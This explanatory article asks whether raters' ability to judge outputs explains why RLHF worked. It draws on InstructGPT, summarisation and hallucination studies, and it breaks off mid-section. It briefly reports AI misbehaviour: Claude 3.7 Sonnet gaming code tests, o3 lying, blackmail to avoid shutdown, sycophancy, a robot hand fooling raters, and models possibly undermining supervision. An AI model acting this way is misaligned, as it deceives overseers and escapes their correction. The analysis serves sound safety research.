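# Raters' ability to judge model outputs as an explanation of why training on human feedback worked

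## The training method and the explanation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers mostly apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after a longer pretraining stage in which the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In RLHF, people called raters compare the model's outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they prefer. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues credit Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard form of the method in 2017. They list OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard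 and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it.

The resulting assistants follow their users' intentions fairly well and mostly avoid harm, which not everyone had expected. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett compared GPT-4 with older writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its warnings about advanced AI. In an essay by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, described the scene in *Fantasia* where an enchanted broom keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it a fairly realistic depiction of AI. GPT-4 rarely makes this kind of mistake. Barnett wrote that it "generally does what I intend rather than what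 I literally asked", and took this as evidence that specifying human values for a machine is easier than MIRI had portrayed.

Barnett roughly summarises the reply from MIRI's researchers as saying that they had always placed most of the difficulty in getting a system to care about human values, not in getting it to understand them. Barnett's own claim is about GPT-4's behaviour, not whether it cares, and that behaviour needs explaining whichever side is right about the older texts. It can't be attributed to RLHF alone, because much of GPT-4's grasp of language and common sense comes from pretraining. Casper and colleagues list RLHF models that revealed private information, stated falsehoods as fact, echoed their users' opinions and gave in to people who deliberately tried to get around their restrictions. An explanation of why RLHF worked also has to account for these failures.

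### How the training works

Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the pretrained model to imitate demonstrations by people. Lecture slides from UT Austin place this step before any comparison of outputs. Later training steps start from the resulting model.

Next, the developer collects human judgements. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax rule, and samples two answers, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A rater reads both and marks the better one. Much of the appeal of this form of the method is that the rater doesn't have to write an answer or give a score. As Casper and colleagues point out, people find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to demonstrate it or write down a rule for it.

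Nobody can ask a rater about every output in a long training run, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It reads an output and returns a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

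The predicted chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A leads by 1, and about 95% if A leads by 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum, over all pairs, of −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output).

The formula treats every choice as a noisy reading of one underlying score, so the effect of raters' errors depends on whether most raters make the same ones. Random errors shrink the gap between the scores but leave the better output ahead. An error that most raters share changes the scores in the same way as a real preference. If 60 raters in 100 choose a false answer over a true one because the false answer sounds more confident, the best-fitting scores put the false answer ahead by ln(60/40), or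 about 0.41.

In the last step the developer trains the language model itself. The model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Pushed without limit, this would drive the model towards whatever strange text happens to get the highest number, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is the average, over the model's own outputs y, of

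r(y) − β × log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the model in training produces y, p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of producing it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers often repeat the whole cycle several times, with new outputs and judgements.

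This objective has an exact best solution, in which p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If β is 0.1, the false answer above, with its lead of ln(60/40), has its odds against the true one multiplied by (60/40)¹⁰, or about 58. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end by giving the false one about 58 times as often as the true one. The number is only an illustration, because real training stops short of the exact solution and real reward models are approximate. But the calculation shows how a modest error that raters share can become a strong habit in the model.

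True quality is how good an output is for its purpose, rater approval is how good the raters think it is, and training reward is the number the reward model returns. The algorithm optimizes only the training reward. In the example, the reward model predicts the raters' votes exactly, so the only gap is between true quality and approval. Approval and reward can also differ when the reward model predicts the raters wrongly, for instance on a kind of output that no rater ever saw. Casper and colleagues warn that a model can exploit the gap between true quality and approval, which they describe as the difference between "what is good and what is evaluated positively".

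### The explanation and where it came from

One explanation of why RLHF worked so well, called evaluator advantage, is that raters' approval stayed close to the true quality of the outputs. Language models were less capable than people at most of what raters asked of them, so raters could usually tell a good output from a bad one.

Evan Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), written first for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, that overseeing systems less smart than people "should not be that hard". A person can read the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did, and judge directly whether it contains a problem. That judgement is ground truth, so developers can keep changing the training and reading new transcripts until the problem goes away. Hubinger thought people could still review the models of late 2025 this way. He grants that some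 transcripts had become long enough for reviewers to want a model's help, but he attributes this to the amount of material and did not think the models were doing anything beyond human understanding.

Jan Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), writes that developers are still doing alignment, the work of making models act as people intend, "on easy mode", because models "aren't really superhuman yet" and people can read and understand their outputs. His evidence is from 2025. Several models from the first half of that year had worrying habits after heavy reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the tests for its code, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Anthropic's researchers then made training data against particular failures, including agentic misalignment (harmful action on the model's own initiative, such as blackmail to avoid a shutdown), which fell to roughly zero in their tests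 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. This is the cycle Hubinger describes, in which people see the fault and train it away. The broader scores Leike cites deserve more caution. One model sets up situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result, and Leike himself calls the measure very imperfect.

Hubinger and Leike are talking about researchers, who can choose which transcripts to read and spend extra time on a difficult one. But developers often pay raters by the example, as Casper and colleagues note, and this gives raters a reason to hurry. So what Anthropic's researchers could see in a transcript is only indirect evidence of what raters could see in a pair of answers. Hubinger and Leike also limit their judgement to the models that existed when they wrote, and both expect model outputs to become harder to judge.

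The idea predates ChatGPT. Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references. The child can ask candidates to explain their strategies, but cannot tell which strategy is sound. If the child picks the candidate who decides most as an eight-year-old would, the company will fail. Giving several candidates a trial and keeping the one under whom things seem to go best favours anyone good at making things seem to go well. The child stands for people who train a model more capable than themselves. Cotra worries that they will reward bad behaviour when it "superficially seems good". In one of her examples, a financial adviser model gets approval for making its customers a lot of money, and learns to put them into Ponzi schemes whose returns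 look excellent.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Leike (then at OpenAI) and Ilya Sutskever, announced a new research team, arguing that current techniques such as RLHF "rely on humans' ability to supervise AI" and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. In Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said it was widely believed that RLHF will not scale, because it "fundamentally assumes that humans really understand what the system is doing". In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that RLHF works very well for current systems but depends on people being able to understand and supervise what the AI does. With superhuman systems, he writes, people will be like first graders supervising people with several doctorates.

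These sources agree, but they are not independent. Three of the statements come from Leike, and Aschenbrenner contributed to the OpenAI announcement. None of the sources measures how often raters were right.

Cotra and OpenAI argue that approval becomes unreliable once the model is more capable than the evaluator. It does not follow that approval is reliable while the model is less capable, which is what would explain RLHF's past success. For example, an eight-year-old will probably hire a bad chief executive, but experienced adults also hire bad ones.

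### Three claims and what would count against them

The explanation contains three claims that can be true or false separately.

*Raters could judge most outputs.* This claim requires that raters usually chose the better output across the range of training prompts. They could sometimes be wrong, since random errors largely cancel out when the reward model is fitted. The claim would be weakened if experts with ample time reviewed the same pairs and kept reversing the raters' choices. It would also be weakened if RLHF had raised true quality just as much on tasks where raters did no better than chance, because something other than their judgement would then explain the improvement. One such explanation is that pretraining had already given the model the relevant concepts and RLHF only led the model to use them.

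*The method's failures cluster where raters could not tell good from bad.* Evidence against this claim would include a large class of faults that training produced even though any rater could have noticed them at a glance. Good results where raters could not judge the outputs would also weaken it. Treating a failure as proof that raters could not see it makes the reasoning circular, because then no failure could count against the claim. A fair test needs a separate measure of what raters could see, such as their accuracy on questions with known answers, or how their verdicts change when they get more time or better information.

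*The method will weaken as models become more capable than their evaluators.* A model that kept gaining in true quality while training on the judgements of less capable people or models would be evidence against this forecast. Researchers who want to test it before models commonly surpass their evaluators have to use deliberately weak evaluators, then work out how far the results apply to ordinary raters and much stronger models.

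The forecast could fail even if raters' judgement explains why training has worked so far. According to Cotra, optimists think that rewarding a model for honest answers where people can check them will probably produce a model that also answers honestly where people are confused or mistaken. If training generalises in that way, evaluators need to be right only on a sample of cases, and the model may become much more capable than they are before training fails. Pessimists expect training to find a model that behaves well in the checked cases for some reason other than honesty. The disagreement is about cases people cannot judge, so their ability to judge outputs does not settle it.

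RLHF could also fail while people can still judge every output they are shown. A footnote in the OpenAI announcement lists two further assumptions that might break down: that models keep generalising favourably once they are in use, and that they cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. If a future model behaves badly because one of these assumptions has failed, we would learn little from it about raters' ability to judge outputs.

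### What it means to be able to check an output

People arguing about RLHF often switch between two meanings of "advantage." It can mean that people are smarter than the model overall, or that a particular rater can tell whether a particular answer is good.

Even for early models, overall capability is a poor guide to whether raters can judge the outputs. In the 2023 interview, Filan remarked that GPT-4 was superhuman in breadth of knowledge, since hardly anyone could know as many facts, but worse at arithmetic than a person with pen and paper. Whether such a system was more capable than its raters therefore depends on the task. A model that is weaker than its rater in most respects can still state a fact that the rater cannot confirm. Raters can also judge work they could not produce themselves, as when a reader who could never write a thriller can tell that one is dull.

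The more useful notion is therefore checkability, which is whether a given evaluator has enough information, skill and time to tell if a particular output is good. Lacking any one of the three can prevent the evaluator from checking the output. Checkability can differ between two answers from the same model. It can also differ between two people reading the same answer, so a developer who hires specialists may get better training data from an unchanged model.

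Raters can lack the information they need to judge an output. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using human feedback on flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it was reaching the object. Looking more carefully at the images would not have helped the raters. A rater who judges a summary without seeing the original text has much the same problem.

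A rater lacks skill when they have all the information they need and still cannot judge the output. The same survey reports a study by William Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators checked a model's summaries with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. The model was well below human ability in most respects, so the finding is hard to reconcile with the capability reading of evaluator advantage. It does not show that every evaluator who missed errors lacked the skill to find them, since people with no time limit may still spend too little time checking.

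A rater who could reach the right verdict may not have enough time to do so. Tracing each claim in a medical answer to its source might take an afternoon, and few developers will pay for that across a hundred thousand comparisons. Long outputs cause the same problem. A rater could check any single step in Hubinger's long transcripts, for example, but there are too many steps to check them all.

These shortages call for different remedies. Developers can show raters more of the evidence and pay for longer, more careful work, so Casper and colleagues class missing information and careless haste as tractable problems that better practice within RLHF could ease. They class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental limit, which developers cannot overcome without moving away from RLHF. The forecast that RLHF will weaken rests mainly on this difficulty, though increasingly long outputs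 would also put pressure on raters' time.

### Two ways to reward the wrong output

A rater can vote for the worse of two outputs for different reasons. In a verification failure, the rater wants the better output but cannot tell which one it is. For example, a car owner might have two mechanics' reports on a rattling engine, one attributing the noise to the timing chain and the other to a loose heat shield. The owner wants the correct diagnosis but cannot tell which report is right, and so chooses the more confidently worded one.

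Preference bias occurs when a rater could tell which output is better, or could easily find out, but rewards something else, such as agreement or polish. For example, a man who knows he has never run more than eight kilometres asks two friends whether he is fit to run a marathon in three weeks. One says no, the other says he will be wonderful, and he thanks the second more warmly.

The reward model cannot distinguish the two cases, because each is recorded as one vote for the worse output and the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the reason behind a vote. An experimenter can separate them by giving the rater the missing information and asking again. The car owner will switch to the other report if an expert opens the engine and shows him the loose shield, but the runner will not change his mind on hearing how far he has run, because he already knew that.

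The difference between verification failures and preference bias matters for the claim that failures cluster where raters could not judge. If evaluator advantage explains why the training worked, verification failures should occur at the edge of the raters' ability, and a more capable or better informed evaluator would reduce them. Preference bias can occur well within that ability, and more capable evaluators may be just as fond of agreement. Real cases often involve both. A rater who likes what an answer says may not bother to check it, and then more time or better reference works help only if the rater is willing to use them.

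## Summaries and instructions, where raters could judge

A summary of a short text is one of the easier outputs to check, because the rater can read the original in a minute or two and see what the summary leaves out or gets wrong. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this task for an early large test of RLHF at OpenAI. They wrote that when summarisation models make up facts, the mistakes are "fairly low-risk and easy to spot", and they expected more powerful systems to make subtler ones. So they already believed that raters could judge summaries, and they collected a good deal of data that helps test this belief.

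### Summarising Reddit posts

The posts came from Reddit, a discussion site where users often add a summary to their long posts. The researchers kept 123,169 posts on subjects that most people can follow, more than half of them from one forum about relationships. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks what to bring on his first date, a bike ride to the beach with a woman he met at a festival. The model had to summarize each post in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a reader who could not see the original.

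Raters, who earned an hourly wage, made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which revealed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already read the post. The researchers explained their own choices on practice examples, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest raters.

On one set of pairs of summaries, a rater picked the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, and two researchers picked the same one 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The margins of error overlap, so raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. This was partly because the researchers had trained the raters towards their own judgement and kept those who agreed with them.

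Some of the remaining disagreement came from pairs in which neither summary was clearly better. In one post, a bride whose mother left when she was 14 worries about bursting into tears in front of her future mother-in-law while trying on wedding dresses. One summary covers more of her worries but wrongly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only the tears. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. Both faults are easy to see after reading the post, so the raters probably disagreed about which was worse.

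Stiennon and colleagues measured how often raters preferred a model's summary to the one the poster had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) won 61% of these comparisons after RLHF, while a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate posters' summaries won 43%. The largest RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better still. Its summaries were longer, which raters tended to like, but it still won about 65% of the time after a statistical correction for length.

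The posters' own summaries were not very hard to beat. The young man's summary describes a first date after three years in a relationship, which muddles his story, while the model's includes the first date, the cycling and the request for tips. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a separate test, using other summaries, in which evaluators preferred those by InstructGPT, a later OpenAI model, to human-written ones only 35% of the time. The Reddit result is better evidence that RLHF improved the model than that the model could summarise better than people in general.

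### Following instructions

Two years later, OpenAI applied the method to almost everything its customers asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and compared outputs. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked four to nine outputs, so a ranking of nine gave 36 pairs. To save money, the researchers usually had only one rater make each comparison.

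Most of the prompts came from customers. Nearly half asked the model to generate text, such as an advertisement or a story about a bear who goes to the beach. A rater can judge such a story by reading it. Another 11% asked for ideas, such as how to regain enthusiasm for a career. Only about 12% were open questions, where a rater might have to know the answer or look it up.

Raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The researchers also hired a second group, who supplied no training data and took no screening test. This group agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The researchers then split the first group into five parts and trained reward models on the choices of four parts at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters left out 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters whose choices they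 were trained on. InstructGPT had therefore learned preferences that extended beyond the 40 people who trained it.

In the best-known result, raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt written to make it follow instructions. Raters also preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The 73% figure is the most useful for judging the effect of raters' comparisons, because the other two include the gain from imitating demonstrations.

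These wins were not always hard for raters to judge. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3's answer was that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because pumpkins are strong magnets. Like other pretrained models, GPT-3 often continued the text instead of attempting the task. A rater needs no special knowledge to prefer an output that attempts an answer. The 1.3B model had presumably learned far less than the 175B one, and it won because following instructions mattered more to raters than the larger model's other abilities. The size result therefore fits evaluator advantage well, but it comes from comparisons that were easy to judge, so it is weak evidence of how raters would do with two competent answers that differ in a detail.

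### Agreement and accuracy

All the agreement figures so far measure how often people made the same choice, but evaluator advantage requires that they chose correctly.

Suppose three raters who know no history compare 100 pairs of answers to history questions, and each always picks the longer answer. They agree on all 100 pairs, but their accuracy depends on how often the longer answer happens to be right, which could be in 80 pairs or only 10.

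Agreement rates can also understate raters' accuracy. If each rater is right 84% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, two raters are both right in about 70.6% of cases (0.84 × 0.84) and both wrong in about 2.6% (0.16 × 0.16). They therefore agree about 73% of the time, which is close to what OpenAI found in both projects. Unrelated mistakes would largely cancel out in the reward model. But raters who were right only 16% of the time would agree just as often.

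One result suggests that many of the raters' mistakes were unrelated. On the Reddit pairs with several votes, Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three raters matched a researcher's choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. A majority vote can only remove errors that raters don't share. The result doesn't show whether raters and researchers shared some errors.

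Testing whether raters can judge outputs requires a case where something other than a vote determines which output is better. The Reddit project comes fairly close. Some raters made small edits to existing summaries to improve them, and other raters compared the two versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the edited version 84% of the time. The standard is still one person's idea of an improvement, but that person had a specific fault in mind, and most of the other raters saw it too.

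The researchers also found that, for news articles, raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary that came with it. This looked like a mistake, so the researchers reviewed a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of them, the raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of those 20, the human summary had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable, which counts in favour of evaluator advantage. However, the review was small, and the reviewers could see the raters' judgements and reasons before reaching their own.

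In an earlier project on the same kind of task, by some of the same people, raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source. The finished model wrote summaries that the raters thought good and the researchers thought fairly poor, though the raters could presumably read the texts as well as anyone. The later project used clearer instructions, regular feedback and constant checks on agreement, and the mismatch largely went away. It also used much larger models, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to better rating. Still, the earlier failure suggests that raters need to know what to look for, even when the model is weak and the task is easy.

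Instructions can also lead raters to make the same errors. When asked the cannonball question, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit of hedging came partly from telling raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters who follow the same instruction will agree with each other even if it goes too far and makes their judgments wrong.

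The agreement figures also come from a favourable sample. The researchers generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. This was sensible and probably helped the training, but the developers partly created the raters' advantage by choosing what they judged. The 73% figure covers only the remaining items, so we cannot infer from it how raters would have done on the ones they skipped.

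Judging may have become harder as the model improved, though the evidence for this in the Reddit data is weak. Two raters agreed 70.8% of the time when both summaries came from the 6.7B model before RLHF, and 60.4% of the time when both came from the same model after RLHF. The standard error on the second figure is almost six points, so the drop may be due to chance. If the drop is real, a harmless explanation is that the summaries became so similar in quality that the choice hardly mattered. Another is that their faults became harder to see, as the forecast of weakening RLHF predicts.

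### Tasks that raters rarely checked

Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English and very little of it concerned computer code, but the model still followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. They also showed both models a short program for counting combinations and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 gave four multiple-choice options without choosing one, and InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, but not quite correctly.

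In these examples, raters' judgments trained the model to follow instructions, mostly in English, and it also followed kinds of instructions that the raters had hardly ever judged. This counts against a simple reading of evaluator advantage, in which RLHF improves only the outputs that raters check. Ouyang and colleagues thought this generalization was important because it would cost too much to have people supervise every task a model performs.

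The evidence is thin, however. The researchers did not measure these abilities and picked the prompts to illustrate them. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could also do such tasks with more careful prompting, and even without it, GPT-3 answered the question about the list correctly around half the time. Much of the ability was therefore already there after pretraining, and RLHF made the model use it more readily.

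Stiennon and colleagues measured a similar effect. They had a 6.7B model trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries summarise news articles, with no further training. Raters gave its summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for human-written summaries and 4.41 for a model that had only imitated Reddit summaries. So most of what the model learned from the comparisons seems to have been about good summaries in general.

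People could have judged all of these outputs. A French speaker could have checked the frog story, a programmer could have checked the explanation of the list, and raters did check the news summaries afterwards. The results show that raters don't have to check every kind of output in advance, so RLHF depends on them less than the simple reading implies. This isn't evidence that a model improves on questions where its raters would have chosen wrongly. The explanation of the code was well-formed but slightly wrong, which is a reason for some caution, since a willingness to answer may generalise more easily than accuracy.

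### When experts disagree

Unlike in the cases so far, experts in some fields do not agree on what makes one output better than another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented messages from people with mental-health problems. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, the psychiatrists separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

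The psychiatrists agreed poorly. The main measure was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors and was 0.269 for all of them together, meaning that about 27% of the variation came from the replies and the rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error. The psychiatrists disagreed more over replies about suicide than over replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, even though the rules for handling suicide risk are clearer.

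The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 96% of those that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, the strict psychiatrist said a reply got a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one only required that the reply not claim to be therapy and that it suggest seeing someone qualified. Both could see what each reply contained, but they held it to different standards.

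The study collected scores rather than comparisons, which limits what we can learn from it about RLHF. If one psychiatrist marks every reply two points lower than another, their scores will never match, but they would still choose the same reply from any pair. The intraclass correlation that Jafari and colleagues used counts this consistent difference in strictness as disagreement, so it probably exaggerates how often the three psychiatrists would have voted differently. On boundaries, however, a rater who gives nearly every reply a 2 would have no preference within most pairs, so the lenient psychiatrist's distinctions would largely decide the result. With only three raters, we can't tell how common each standard is in the profession.

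Even so, the study shows a limit to what more raters can do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the feedback used in RLHF as noisy and also heterogeneous, meaning that it varies between raters. Adding raters reduces noise but does not settle disagreements about standards. Suppose 60 out of 100 psychiatrists prefer a reply without a reminder that it comes from an AI, and 40 prefer one with it. The reward model will score the majority's reply higher, just as it would if the 40 had misread the question. Averaging scores has a similar fault, because a 4 and a 2 become a 3, a score that neither psychiatrist gave.

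This case does not fit neatly under verification failure or preference bias. The disagreement comes partly from missing information. The strict psychiatrist pointed out that a rater knows nothing about the user's circumstances, such as how isolated they are or whom they might consult, and that the effects of a reply may take months to appear. Knowing more might bring the three closer together, but it would not tell them whether an AI should always say that it is an AI. A developer who wants a model to behave consistently on that point has to choose a standard before asking raters to apply it.

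## Invented facts

A rater can check a summary against the original post, but usually has no source for checking a claim about the world. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. A rater who had never heard of Kalai could not have told that any of the dates was wrong.

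Hallucination therefore looks like good evidence that RLHF fails where raters can't tell good outputs from bad. But a model might also invent facts for reasons unrelated to raters, in which case it would do so even if raters could check everything.

### Three explanations

Under the rater account, models invent facts because of the comparisons used to train them. Suppose a user asks who designed a small Victorian railway bridge. One answer gives an engineer's name and a year, and the other is "I don't know." A rater with three minutes and no reference books can't check the name, and prefers the first answer because it looks more useful. The reward model then learns to score specific, confident answers highly, whether or not they are true. Eric Mitchell similarly argues in his Stanford dissertation that annotators often prefer an eloquent answer to a more factual one. They may be unable to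 check the facts, or may care more about the prose. If raters' ignorance is the cause, hallucination should increase during RLHF and fall when raters have better sources or more time.

According to the demonstration account, models invent facts because of the earlier training step, in which they learn to imitate people's answers. The Decoder reported that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this explanation in a 2023 talk, describing a model as holding a store of facts from pretraining, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. If the fine-tuning data includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, and the model has already read that it is science fiction, the model learns to give answers it knows. If the data includes a question about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model never came across *Solo* in pretraining, it learns to give a title without knowing one.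 The demonstration is correct, so even a perfectly informed rater would approve of it, but the person writing it can't see what the model knows.

Schulman hoped that reinforcement learning would teach models when to express doubt, but he said raters often lack the information to verify a statement, so RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". A comparison also records only which answer is better, not by how much.

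Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove them because on most tests a guess might earn a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If they are right, models should hallucinate before any rater has seen their outputs, and should keep hallucinating when a machine does the scoring, as long as it gives no credit for abstaining.

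All three causes could operate in the same model. The important question for evaluator advantage is how much hallucination would remain if raters could check every fact.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues start with an ideal case in which the training text contains no falsehoods. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. They then imagine a sorting test. Half of the test statements come from the same distribution as the training text, half are errors picked at random, and the task is to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test. It counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The main result is

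err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test statements it misclassifies. The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies, as the gap between the share of training text above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the model's outputs above it. The model's error rate is therefore at least about twice the rate at which it fails to tell valid statements from errors, minus two corrections that are usually small after pretraining.

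A numerical example shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose 20% of the training text is true statements that the model gives a probability below the threshold, such as the birthdays of obscure people. The model sorts these wrongly, and since training text makes up half of the test, they add 10 percentage points to its sorting error. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 20% of its own outputs also fall below the threshold. Few of these outputs can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. If |V|/|E| is 1%, at least 19% of the model's outputs are errors.

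How often a model invents facts depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

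This line of theory began with a 2024 paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which used an odd definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the paper counts as a fact any statement the training distribution can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" by stating a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The newer theorem avoids this by separating valid statements from errors at the start.

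The theorem also allows for a model that makes no errors. One that answered every question with "I don't know" would make none, but it would be badly calibrated, so δ would be large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. The theorem explains why a pretrained model makes things up, but not why further training fails to stop it.

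### What a guess is worth

The second half of the scoring account is about incentives. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, which is more than the model would get for saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model scores higher by saying "I don't know".

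If a guess has a chance p of being right and an error carries a penalty L, the guess earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. The table below applies the rule to a hypothetical test of 100 questions. Each of two models can answer 60 questions correctly and has a 30% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40.

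| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | 44 | −12 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave a little. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

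Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores affect models indirectly, because developers rely partly on them when choosing data, algorithms and finished models. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much hallucination it causes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical".

Raters can create the same incentive more directly. An answer key gives a guess credit only when it is right, but a rater who can't check facts and finds "I don't know" unhelpful will also prefer a wrong guess to an honest refusal. The explanations based on raters and on scoring therefore overlap. Giving raters an answer key would remove the reward for wrong guesses, but a model would still gain by guessing if raters rated "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer.

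### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the demonstration account on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. To find out which facts the model already knew, they asked it a question about each fact with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, as was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

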